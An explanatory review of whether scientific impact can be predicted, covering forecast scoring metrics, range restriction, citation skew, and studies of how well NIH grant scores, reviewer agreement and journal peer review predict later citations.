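# Empirical evidence on whether scientific impact can be predicted in advance

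## What it means to predict scientific success

Research funders and journals have to choose between pieces of work before anyone knows how much they will matter. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score grant proposals and funds mostly those with the best scores. Such choices are implicit forecasts, and researchers who study science have compared many of them with what happened years later. They have also tested forecasts from formulas that extrapolate from early citations, prediction markets in which scientists trade contracts on the result of an experiment, and language models. How good any of these forecasts looks depends a great deal on what counts as success and how the forecast is scored.

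### Impact, validity and expert agreement

Impact is the later influence of research. Most studies measure it by citations, which are references from later papers, and a few rely on patents, prizes or practical use. *A review of scientific impact prediction* (Xia, Li and Li, 2022) lists several citation outcomes that can be forecast, including how many citations a paper will have after a set number of years, whether it will rank in the top 1%, 10% or 20%, and whether it will become a "sleeping beauty", a paper that others ignore for years and then take up.

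A finding is valid if it is true. Researchers usually test validity by replication, in which a team runs the same test on new data and counts a success if the effect is statistically significant in the original direction. Replication is also a proxy, because it can miss a real effect or differ from the original study in a detail that matters. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied thirteen definitions to one set of papers and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

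A paper can have high impact without being valid, so someone who is good at predicting impact may be unable to predict which findings will hold up. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that papers that failed to replicate in three replication projects were cited more than those that replicated. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* found that citations do not predict replicability. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, estimated that citations drop by an average of 14% once a failed replication is public.

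Agreement with other experts is the easiest target to measure, and people often mistake it for impact or validity. In a typical test, a panel picks the better of two proposals, and then a new reviewer or a language model chooses between the same two. Researchers can calculate the share of matching choices the same afternoon, without waiting for citations or replications. But a match with the panel is evidence about impact or validity only to the extent that the panel can predict them. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, compared citations with the quality scores that expert assessors gave to 87,739 journal articles from UK universities, and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5 depending on the field. Even a model that reproduced those assessors' scores perfectly would therefore be a middling guide to citations.

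### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a funder backs ten projects and a forecaster gives each one, in advance, a probability of receiving at least 100 citations after ten years, which we count as success. The numbers are invented.

| Project | Forecast | Citations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 600 | yes |
| B | 60% | 30 | no |
| C | 45% | 120 | yes |
| D | 35% | 25 | no |
| E | 30% | 10 | no |
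| F | 20% | 180 | yes |
| G | 15% | 15 | no |
| H | 10% | 10 | no |
| I | 10% | 5 | no |
| J | 5% | 5 | no |

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the relationship between two quantities follows a straight line. With success coded as 1 and failure as 0, the forecasts correlate with the outcomes at r = 0.46. Squaring r gives the share of variance explained, so the forecasts explain about 21% of the variance in outcomes. An r of 0.2 would explain only 4%.

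AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the forecaster ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Three successes and seven failures make 21 pairs. Project A outranks all seven failures, C outranks six and F outranks four, so 17 of the 21 are in the right order and the AUC is 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Classification accuracy is the share of yes-or-no calls that are correct. If a forecast above 50% counts as a yes, the forecaster says yes to A and B. That call is right for A and wrong for B, and the forecaster misses C and F, which leaves seven correct calls out of ten. Saying no to every project would also have scored 70%, because only 30% of them succeeded. The share of all cases that succeed is the base rate, and accuracy means little without it. Where one project in a hundred succeeds, saying no to every project is 99% accurate.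 Where about half succeed, as in many replication projects, it is about 50% accurate, and an accuracy of 70% would show real skill.

A second problem with a low base rate is that even a fairly accurate screening method can flag mostly failures. Suppose a method flags 80% of the eventual successes and 20% of the eventual failures. If half of all projects succeed, four out of five flagged projects are successes. If only 1% succeed, then among 1,000 projects the method flags 8 successes and 198 failures, so fewer than one flag in 25 is right. *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2010) makes the related point that a strong correlation between reviewers' ratings and later citations is not enough to show that the reviewing is useful, because that also depends on the base rate and the share of submissions the journal accepts.

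The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The gap for project A is 0.3, which squares to 0.09. Project F succeeded despite a forecast of 20%, so its gap is 0.8, which squares to 0.64. The average over all ten projects is 0.165. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, and always forecasting the base rate of 30% would score 0.21, so the forecaster improved on the base rate by about a fifth. This benchmark depends on the base rate itself. If only 10% of projects succeeded, a forecaster could score 0.09 by saying 10% every time.

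Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. The five highest forecasts in the table average 48%, and two of those five projects succeeded. The five lowest average 12%, and one succeeded. The match is about as close as it can be with so few projects.

Good calibration and good ranking are separate skills. If every forecast were divided by ten, A would get 7% and J would get 0.5%. The order would be the same, so the AUC would stay at 0.81 and r at 0.46. But the forecaster would expect 0.3 successes where there were three, and the Brier score would rise to 0.274, worse than forecasting 50% every time. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, therefore treat both AUC and a calibration plot as essential to report. A funder with a fixed budget who only has to rank proposals can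 tolerate poor calibration, but a funder who has to decide whether any proposal is worth the money needs well-calibrated forecasts.

### Range restriction

All ten projects in the table went ahead. In practice, funders reject most proposals, and a rejected proposal usually leaves no project to measure. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) reports that NIH funded 17.4% of applications for a standard grant, and that nearly all the funded ones were among the best-scoring 30%. Rejected manuscripts are easier to follow because authors send them to other journals, though those that stay unpublished gather few citations. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) reports that 243 of the 331 papers one journal had rejected later appeared in another. The comparison is still imperfect,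 since the journal a paper appears in may affect how many people read it.

Studying only the cases that passed a selection weakens the correlation between score and outcome, an effect known as range restriction. Lindner and Nakamura give a classic example from pilot training. Scores on a screening test correlated at 0.64 with completing the course, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The correlation was lower because the applicants who differed most in ability were no longer in the sample. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, quote Cyril Burt's old complaint about the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an exam by how well it ranks the people it has let in.

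A standard formula, which goes back to the psychologist Robert Thorndike, estimates what the correlation would have been among all applicants:

ρ = (S/s) · r / √(1 + r² · (S²/s² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the selected cases, s is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of their scores, and ρ and S are the estimated correlation and the standard deviation of scores for all applicants. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the funder takes the top fifth. S is then about 2.14 times s. If r among the funded projects is 0.20, the numerator is 2.14 × 0.20 = 0.428 and the denominator is √(1 + 0.04 × 3.58) = 1.069, so ρ is 0.40. The variance explained rises from 4% to 16%.

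*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) sets out the formula's assumptions. The relation between score and outcome must be a straight line over the whole range, with equal scatter around it. Nobody can check either assumption for the rejected proposals. The formula also assumes that the funder selected on the score alone, but funders weigh other things too. A proposal with a poor score is funded only if it is strong in some other way, which further hides how well the score predicts success. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated a school that admits a fifth of its applicants on two criteria combined, one of them an entrance test. The correlation between the test and later success fell from 0.57 among all applicants to 0.37 among those admitted. In repeated runs, the simple formula's corrected estimate was still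 about 0.1 too low.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. In the example above, if the evidence from funded projects only places r between 0.1 and 0.3, then ρ lies between 0.21 and 0.56. A correlation of zero stays at zero. Range restriction is a good reason to doubt that a weak correlation among funded projects proves peer review useless, but it is not evidence that peer review works. If selection has any merit, the success rate of the chosen projects will also overstate the base rate among all applicants.

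### A few projects take most of the citations

The most-cited tenth of articles published in 2010 received nearly half of all citations, according to Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2016), in *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions*. Citations are also concentrated within single careers. For a group of world-leading scientists, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that the top tenth of articles received 71% of citations and the top hundredth received 30%. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that seven of roughly 2,000 papers had more than 1,000 citations, enough to raise the mean for the whole field. Miura and Sakata (2025), in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, found that citations were more unequally distributed among preprints, which are papers posted online before journal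 review, than in comparable journals, in computer science among other fields.

The invented table has the same shape, with 600 of its 1,000 citations going to project A. A funder who had backed only the five projects with the highest forecasts would have averaged 157 citations per project, compared with 43 for the other five. But three of the funder's five projects would have failed, and the median among the five would have been 30 citations. A forecast can therefore greatly raise a portfolio's average citations and still be a poor guide to most of its projects.

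The gain also depends on a single project. If A and F swapped citation counts, both would still be successes, and AUC, accuracy and Brier score would not change, because they depend only on which projects passed 100 citations. But the five favourites would now average fewer citations than the rest (73 against 127), and the correlation between the forecasts and the raw citation counts would drop from 0.65 to 0.09. To keep one or two very highly cited projects from deciding the result, many researchers take logarithms of the counts, as Thelwall and colleagues did, or use ranks or a cut-off such as the top 10%. This makes the statistics steadier, but a measure that treats 100 citations and 600 as the same success cannot show whether a forecaster can spot the rare project that outweighs all the others.

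### Citations as a measure of value

Researchers cite work to give background, to refute it, or to show that they have improved on it, and they favour well-known scholars, friends and editors. Thelwall and colleagues, who review these objections to citation counts, add that citation databases leave out many books and reports, and that citations at best reflect influence on other scholars, which is only one part of quality, along with rigour, originality and benefit to society. No field they examined had a citation count above which every article was excellent. The amount and speed of citation also differ between fields, so raw counts can't be compared across them without adjustment.

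Lindner and Nakamura argue that citation metrics alone are not a valid measure of scientific impact. They say authors choose references for how persuasive they are, so striking positive results collect far more citations than equally relevant null results. Rewarding scientists for citations then encourages small studies and selective reporting, which produce findings that do not replicate.

Miura and Sakata found that author prestige contributes substantially to the inequality among preprints. If fame attracts citations regardless of a paper's merit, a predictor based on the author's fame may forecast attention well but merit badly, and researchers could not detect this from citation counts alone.

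The argument for using citations is that each one acknowledges a debt, so a citation count roughly measures how often other scholars found a piece of work useful. Averaging over many papers tends to cancel out idiosyncratic reasons for citing, but not consistent biases, such as the one towards famous authors. Citations correlated positively with expert judgement in all 34 fields that Thelwall and colleagues examined, though the correlation was weak in some.

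Citation counts are also easier to obtain than expert judgments. Xia and colleagues call the citation count simple, standard and objective, and it already exists for millions of papers going back decades. Expert review is slow and has its own faults. The UK's 2021 national assessment covered 185,594 pieces of research and needed more than 1,000 assessors, who each graded about 370 over roughly a year. For some of that work, no assessor had the right specialist knowledge. Researchers' careers already depend on quantitative indicators. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites a survey in which 55% of researchers reported that assessments of their work relied entirely or mostly on them.

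## NIH grant review scores and the results of funded grants

NIH records the score that reviewers gave each application, and scientists usually name the grant that funded their work when they publish. Researchers can therefore match a forecast made before a project began with the papers and citations the project produced, and they have done so for more than 100,000 projects. Most of these studies cover the R01, NIH's standard grant, which typically funds one defined project for up to five years.

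### From reviews to a percentile score

NIH sends each application to a study section, a panel of scientists who work in the field. At least three members read it closely, write critiques and give it preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then meets and discusses roughly the better-scoring half of its applications. Every member then gives each discussed application a final score, and the average of these final scores is its overall impact score. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes this as the normal process. Because of record numbers of applications, panels now discuss only 30% to 35% of them, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*.

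The percentile score turns the average into a rank. Lindner and Nakamura define it as the percentage of all applications reviewed by the study section that scored as well or better. If a study section reviewed 300 applications and 36 of them, including the one being ranked, scored at least as well, the percentile score is 12. Ranks are easier to compare across study sections than raw scores, because some study sections score more generously than others.

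NIH's institutes fund the grants, and each has its own budget and area of medicine. About half of them used to set a payline, the worst percentile score they would normally fund, but NIH announced that institutes would stop relying on paylines from January 2026 (NIH, 2025). Institutes always made exceptions to their paylines. In Lindner and Nakamura's data on new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008, institutes funded about 95% of those in the best 10 percentiles, 86% of those between 10 and 15, 57% of those between 15 and 20, and 3% of those between 35 and 40. About 15% of awards went to applications that would not have been funded if institutes had gone by score alone.

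DrugMonkey, a pseudonymous scientist who sits on NIH panels, reports in the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026) that the overall success rate fell from about 20% to about 13% in fiscal year 2025. The score at which NIH funds practically every application moved from roughly the 9th percentile to the 4th. With funding this tight, applicants and funders need to know whether scores can separate very good applications from one another.

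### Early studies at single institutes

Jeremy Berg, who directed the National Institute of General Medical Sciences until 2011, was among the first to compare scores with results. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, say his analysis of more than 400 renewals (applications to extend an existing grant) found no correlation between percentile score and the number of papers. But Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, list an analysis that Berg published in 2011 among those that found a moderate correlation. Because these accounts conflict, Berg's work is weak evidence on whether scores predict results.

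Danthi and colleagues (2014) followed 1,492 R01 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and found no association between percentile score and later papers or citations, even after adjusting for many other variables. Gallo and Glisson criticize the study for measuring output per dollar. Large grants tend to produce less per dollar than small ones, and institutes cut the budgets of poorly scored projects more heavily. Dividing by cost could therefore hide a real link between scores and total output.

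*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, a larger study of the same institute, suggests that this happened, though its abstract reports a "modest association" between percentile score and results. The study covers 6,873 new cardiovascular R01 grants from 1980 to 2011, which produced 62,468 articles. Of these, 22% were among the most-cited tenth for their topic and year, more than twice the average rate. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, gives the study's AUC as 0.52 for distinguishing grants that produced a top-tenth article from those that did not, which is barely better than chance. Words like "modest" and "moderate" are common in this literature, and they can describe forecasts that are nearly useless for choosing between two projects.

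### Li and Agha's study of 137,215 grants

In *Big names or big ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) assembled data on the 137,215 scored R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers. The average percentile score was 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.2. As is usual with citations, a few grants received a large share. The median grant received 116 citations, while the mean was 291 and the standard deviation was 574.

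Reviewers know who the applicant is, so a panel could look prescient simply by rewarding people who already publish a lot of well-cited work. Li and Agha wanted to know whether the score carries information that a funder could not get from the applicant's CV. They used Poisson regression, a standard model for counts:

expected citations = exp(β × percentile score + controls)

Each additional point multiplies the expected number of citations by exp(β). Without controls, β was −0.0203, so a score one standard deviation (10.17 points) worse went with 18.6% fewer expected citations, since exp(−0.0203 × 10.17) = 0.81. Li and Agha then added controls one group at a time. The table shows the drop in expected citations for a score one standard deviation worse.

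| Controls added at this step | Citations | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18.6% | −14.6% |
| Study section, year and institute | −19.6% | −8.8% |
| Applicant's past papers and citations | −15.2% | −7.4% |
| Degrees and years of experience | −15.4% | −7.5% |
| Previous NIH grants | −15.2% | −7.4% |
| Rank of university, gender and ethnicity | −14.8% | −7.3% |

The second row compares only grants that the same study section reviewed in the same year. This removes the advantage of older grants, which have had more time to collect citations, and of fields where papers cite more, yet the result for citations hardly changes. The applicant's publication record accounts for about a fifth of what remains. Further controls make little difference, which Li and Agha take as a sign that unmeasured prestige is not driving the result either. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since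 a few tiers of university rank are a crude measure of fame. Their test on newcomers is more persuasive. Each point of worse score went with 1.43% fewer citations for applicants who had never held an NIH grant and 1.46% fewer for those who had. Scores predicted citations somewhat better for renewals (1.8% per point) than for new projects (1.3%), plausibly because reviewers of a renewal can see how the work has gone so far.

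The differences were larger for the most highly cited papers. With all controls in place, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16.0% fewer papers in the most-cited 5% for their year, 19.1% fewer in the top 1%, and 22.1% fewer in the top 0.1%, as well as about 14% fewer patents. Scores were most informative among the best-scored grants. Grants scoring near 0 each produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers than grants scoring near 10, a difference as large as the average number per grant. The difference between grants scoring 20 and 30 was only 0.0004. Scores had no visible relation to the number of papers in the least-cited fifth, so they did not help in avoiding weak work.

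Among the roughly 1,400 grants (about 1%) with scores worse than 50, the relationship reversed, and worse scores went with more citations. NIH staff must have chosen these projects against the panel's advice. Li and Agha conclude that when staff make these rare exceptions, they find projects that do better than their scores suggest. That is plausible, but an institute funds a proposal with a very poor score only if someone has strong reasons to back it, so these grants are not a random sample of badly scored applications. Their success shows that staff can sometimes identify good projects that the panel scored badly, but not how well staff would do if they chose most of the grants.

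### The reanalysis by Fang, Bowen and Casadevall

Fang and colleagues objected that many grants in this sample had scores that would give them no chance of being funded today. Paylines seldom go beyond the 20th percentile, so they reanalyzed only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. Among these, each extra point went with 9.6 fewer citations on average, but the score explained only 0.78% of the variance. A random forest, a machine-learning method that does not assume a linear relationship, explained hardly more, at 0.98%. The AUC for telling grants with above-median citations from the rest was 0.54, again close to chance.

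Fang and colleagues also report that 334 (17%) of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of 0, the best possible, received no citations. This probably overstates how many of these projects failed, because the data include only papers that acknowledged the grant and appeared within five years, and some scientists forget the acknowledgement. Fang and colleagues also give no matching figure for worse scores. If 30% of grants at the 20th percentile went uncited, for example, the 17% would be evidence in favour of peer review.

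They concluded that reviewers could save time by identifying the top 20% of applications and letting chance or the agency's priorities decide among them. (A later section takes up funding lotteries.)

### How both papers can be right

Li and Agha report how much the average changes with the score, while Fang and colleagues report how well the score predicts a single grant. In an ordinary linear regression on the full sample, without controls, Li and Agha found 5.3 fewer citations for each point of worse score. Over one standard deviation of scores that comes to

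5.3 × 10.17 ≈ 54 citations.

Fifty-four citations is 18.5% of the mean of 291, which matches the first row of the table above. But the standard deviation across individual grants is 574 citations. The correlation between score and citations is therefore 54/574 = 0.094, which means that score explains 0.9% of the variance in citations. Li and Agha's data therefore give almost the same result as the "about 1%" that Fang and colleagues reported for the top 20 percentiles.

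Two grants with identical scores typically differ by hundreds of citations, so comparing two grants can't reveal a difference of 54. With two groups of 1,000 grants each, chance alone would make the averages differ by about 26 citations (574 × √(2/1,000)), so a real gap of 54 would usually be detectable. NIH funds thousands of projects a year, so a 15% gain in average citations is worthwhile for the agency. An applicant who scored 14 and lost to someone who scored 9 can still fairly attribute much of that outcome to luck.

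The calculation also shows that removing the scores above 20 did little to the already tiny correlation, which was 0.094 in the full sample and 0.088 (the square root of 0.0078) in the restricted one. Gallo and Glisson are therefore wrong to write that it "disappeared" once Fang and colleagues removed the poorer scores. A narrower range of scores should normally weaken a correlation noticeably, but it did not here because the relation is steeper among the best scores. Each one-point worsening in score went with 9.6 fewer citations among grants in the best 20 percentiles and 5.3 fewer across all funded grants.

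The two papers do disagree about the top of the range. Fang and colleagues accept that grants scoring 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but argue that scores from 3 to 20 cannot separate good projects from better ones. However, when Li and Agha limited their regression to scores of 15 or better, each one-point worsening in score was associated with 2.9% fewer citations, nearly double the figure for the whole sample. At that rate, a grant at the 15th percentile would receive about 25% fewer citations than one at the 5th.

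Fang and colleagues' test was likely to miss a gradual slope. They grouped grants by percentile point and tested whether each group differed significantly from every group with a worse score, including its immediate neighbour. A typical group has about 5,000 grants, and citations in this sample have a standard deviation of about 600, so chance alone would make neighbouring averages differ by around 12 citations. A steady decline of 9.6 citations per point would not stand out. Li and Agha's regression has the opposite weakness, because the grants at 0, 1 and 2 might produce much of its slope by themselves. A slope for scores of 3 to 20 alone would settle the matter, but neither paper reports one.

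Later authors have tended to repeat the stronger claim. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports essentially no signal between the 2nd and 20th percentiles and cites the AUC of 0.54 as support, but that AUC covers all grants from 0 to 20, including the top 2%. The same article suggests that the top 2% might do better because their applicants are famous, which attracts both good scores and citations. Li and Agha's controls are evidence that fame isn't the whole explanation, though they applied them to the full range of scores and not to the top 2% separately. Scores probably carry some information throughout the top 20 percentiles, most of it near the very top, but far too little at any point to justify confidence about a single grant.

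### Comparisons with unfunded and marginal projects

The studies discussed so far compare funded grants with each other, but many others compare the people a funder chose with the people it turned down. Gallo and Glisson found 48 studies of whether grant review predicts later results. Of the 34 that included unfunded applicants, 31 (91%) found at least some evidence that it does. Of the 14 that included only funded applicants, 10 (71%) found such evidence. The other four in this second group found none; two of them measured citations per dollar, one had a sample of only 40, and the fourth was the paper by Fang and colleagues.

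These percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. "Some evidence" includes very small effects, and a count of studies gives a sample of 20 the same weight as one of 130,000. Funding also pays for staff and equipment, so funded applicants might have done better than unfunded ones even if the funder had chosen them at random. Gallo and Glisson acknowledge this problem. They conclude overall that reviewers can tell poor proposals from decent ones but not good proposals from great ones. They also reanalysed 227 biomedical awards, each of about $1 million over four years, and found that a third had led to no publications. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5, those projects had a median score of 1.9, compared with 1.7 for the projects that did publish.

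Sabrina Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found a way to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the choice. The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small businesses, and in each competition its officials rank the applicants and fund those above a cut-off. Firms just above and just below the line should be much alike, so a sudden jump in results at the line must come from the grant. Howell found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital and also increased its patents and revenue. The ranks themselves had little relation to how firms did once she accounted for the award. A simple comparison of winners and losers would have made these officials look like good forecasters, when the grant was doing most of the work. The result concerns companies and government officials, not academic study sections, but it is a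 good reason to discount Gallo and Glisson's 91%. (Studies of scientists who narrowly missed a grant use a similar design, and a later section covers them.)

The US economic stimulus of 2009 gave NIH extra money at short notice, and institutes used some of it to fund applications that they would otherwise have rejected. *Project selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2015) compared these projects with those funded from the regular budget. The regular projects produced more papers each, and those papers had more impact and were more likely to be among the most influential. Characteristics that reviewers could see, such as the make-up of the research team, explained most of the gap. This fits Li and Agha's finding that better-scored grants do better on average, but gives less support to their claim that scores contain much information beyond the applicant's record.

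Grants funded by the same stimulus at the heart and lung institute seemed to show the reverse. Wang describes a 2015 study by Danthi and colleagues that compared 165 R01 grants that had missed the institute's usual funding cutoff with 458 that had met it. The two groups did not differ significantly in citation impact per million dollars. The grants that missed the cutoff were shorter and had smaller budgets, so they could easily have produced less per project and still matched the others per dollar. The result per project matters to a funder choosing between two equally expensive projects, while the result per dollar matters to one deciding whether to spread its budget over more, smaller grants. With only 165 grants that missed the cutoff, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

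### How far reviewers agree with each other

If two reviewers give the same application unrelated scores, at least one of the scores is mostly noise. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications in cancer research. Two scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for two different applications, and reviewers differed widely in how they turned the weaknesses they found into scores.

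NIH had eventually funded all 25 of those applications, some after revision, so the reviewers were ranking a set with few weak applications, and this range restriction lowers measured agreement. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites seven earlier studies with reliabilities from 0.00 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement, and notes that several used only a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18%. Reliability was about 0.6 in an analysis of complete sets of applications. Reviewers therefore agree reasonably well on which applications are poor but hardly at all on which of the strong ones are best.

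Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, studied 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The average correlation between scores was 0.24 for reviewers of the same application and 0.38 for members of the final panels. The best language model's scores correlated at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, so they agreed with a human reviewer's scores only slightly less than another human's did. Yusuf did not test whether the model's or the reviewers' scores predicted the results of funded grants.

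Reviewers disagree enough to change which grants are funded. Wang summarises an Australian study by Graves and colleagues (2011) that simulated different draws of reviewers and found that 59% of 620 funded grants would have missed out on funding in at least some draws. Discussion does not reliably solve the problem. Wang cites experiments in which members of NIH-style panels agreed more with each other after discussion, but panels scoring the same applications disagreed more with one another.

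Noise in the scores still cannot explain most of their weak link to citations. A measurement's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, the average of three has a reliability of (3 × 0.24)/(1 + 2 × 0.24) = 0.49, so its correlation with citations can be at most √0.49 = 0.70. Even if agreement among strong applications were as low as 0.05, the limit would be 0.37. The correlation in Li and Agha's data was 0.094. Unless agreement among strong applications is practically zero, as Pier and colleagues found, most of the unpredictability must come from the research itself and from chance in which papers get cited. Adding reviewers would make the scores more consistent but not much better at predicting citations.

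### The argument that such tests are invalid

Lindner and Nakamura reject correlating scores with citations altogether. Both worked at NIH's Center for Scientific Review, which runs most of the study sections, so they had an interest in the answer, but they support their argument with data. Their reasons include the problems described in the previous section (range restriction, the hand-picking of badly scored applications and the faults of citation counts) and what happens between the review and the award.

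The project that reviewers score differs from the one that later produces the papers, because institutes negotiate changes with applicants after review. An applicant might drop a flawed experiment or add missing information, but the score stays the same. In the 2007 and 2008 data, awarded budgets were smaller and projects shorter than applicants had requested, and both gaps grew as scores got worse.

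Most of these problems would make scores look less predictive than they are, because they improve the results of badly scored grants. The smaller budgets of those grants would make scores look more predictive, since a project with less money usually publishes less. Fang and colleagues raise this as a reason to doubt even the weak correlation they found. But when Li and Agha controlled for the size of the award, their estimate did not change.

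The two sides also differ on how often institutes depart from the ranking. Li and Agha defended their use of funded grants partly on the grounds that NIH funds fewer than 3% of cases out of order. Lindner and Nakamura put the figure at 15%, and Fang and colleagues cite a government audit that found 13% of R01 awards from 2003 to 2007 had scores worse than the payline. The higher figures look more reliable, because Li and Agha had no data on which grants were exceptions. But their result does not depend on the 3% figure, because they found the stronger relationship between scores and results among applications with scores of 15 or better. Institutes funded almost 93% of those applications, which leaves little room for hand-picking.

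So the critique weakens the null results more than the positive ones. A study like Danthi and colleagues' can't show that peer review fails, because its design would hide much of any success. Lindner and Nakamura are also right that nobody has run the proper test, in which an agency would fund applications chosen at random from the whole range. Until an agency does, we will have little evidence of how useful NIH scores are for rejecting the worst half of applications, which may be their main use.

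Conference papers offer a partial substitute for grant proposals, because rejected papers often appear elsewhere and collect citations. Wang studied 10,625 submissions that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted a few more papers, choosing the rejected ones with the highest average scores would have added better-cited papers than choosing at random. This was true for every number of extra places that Wang tried with a two-year citation window. Scores therefore partly predicted citations even below the cut-off. The comparison covers only the roughly 70% of rejected papers whose citations Wang could verify, and a finished paper is easier to judge than a plan.

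### NIH's proposal to stop reporting scores

In August 2026 NIH proposed to stop giving overall scores and percentiles to applicants and its own staff, partly because of the scores' "imperfect discriminative ability." A working group had reviewed the research on how well the scores predict results. Panels would still vote, but people outside the review would see the overall result only as one of three labels: "most competitive" for the top 25% of scores, "competitive" for the next 25%, and "not discussed" for the rest. NIH would still release reviewers' written critiques and their scores on individual criteria. Staff would then choose within each group based on the critiques and the agency's priorities.

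The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) asked NIH to withdraw the plan. It argued that the overall score is the only output that reflects the whole panel's votes after discussion, and that "imperfect information is far more useful than none". AIBS is not a neutral party, since it sells peer review services and employed Gallo and Glisson when they wrote their review, but the evidence supports it on this point. Even Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better did significantly better than the rest, and Li and Agha found the steepest relationship between scores and results among the best scores. A single label for the top 25% would discard the distinctions best supported by evidence. NIH's case would be stronger if staff judgment could make up for that loss, but the main evidence that it could is the small and carefully chosen group of exceptions in Li and Agha's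 data.

### Applications written with AI

Li and Agha's data end in 2008, before applicants could use large language models to write proposals. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers the period since these models became common. It uses confidential records from two large US universities of about 4,100 applications to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of non-medical science, including applications that failed. It combines these with public data on about 74,000 NIH and 57,000 NSF awards from 2021 to 2025.

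The study estimated how much of each abstract came from AI by comparing its wording with abstracts from 2021 and with the same abstracts rewritten by a language model. The estimates rose sharply from 2023 and fell into two clusters, one near zero and the other around 10% to 15% of sentences. The main analysis compares each scientist only with themselves, so differences in talent between scientists who use AI and those who don't cannot explain the result.

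At NIH, applications with high AI use (at the 75th percentile) were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use (at the 25th), a large advantage when the success rate is in the teens. Among funded projects, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 5% more papers, but not with significantly more papers in the most-cited 5% or 1%. At NSF, AI use was not significantly associated with either funding or output. At both agencies, proposals with heavier AI use were closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. Style alone does not seem to explain this similarity, because having a model rewrite old abstracts hardly changed how distinctive they were by the same measure.

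AI may help applicants write the kind of proposal that NIH panels like, which would make a good score a weaker sign of important work. The extra papers are some evidence against this, since they suggest that the panels were not simply fooled by better prose. Qian and colleagues also caution that scientists may use AI mainly for safe, incremental projects, which would be easier to fund and quicker to publish even without it. They observed funding decisions, not review scores, so the advantage could have arisen in decisions by the institutes' staff as well as in the panels' reviews. They could follow the papers for only one or two years after each award, too short a time to rule out highly cited work that takes longer to appear.

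## Reviewers' verdicts on papers and unusual ideas

Reviewers of a finished paper know much more than a grant panel does, because they can see the results and check the reasoning instead of guessing whether the experiments will work. If expert judgement predicts impact well at any stage, it should do so when reviewers assess finished papers.

### Manuscripts sent to three medical journals

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals accepted 62 and rejected 946. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts. The study scored the reviewers' reports numerically and compared the scores with the citations each article eventually received.

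On average, accepted manuscripts received more citations than rejected ones, and within each group, those with better review scores tended to receive more. Among the rejected manuscripts, those that editors had sent to reviewers also tended to receive more citations than those that editors had rejected without review (desk rejection).

Some of the citation gap between accepted and rejected papers may come from where they were published. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* controls for this by comparing papers within the journal that finally published them. It found that manuscripts previously rejected by another journal received on average only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that published them. The earlier rejection was therefore informative about later citations.

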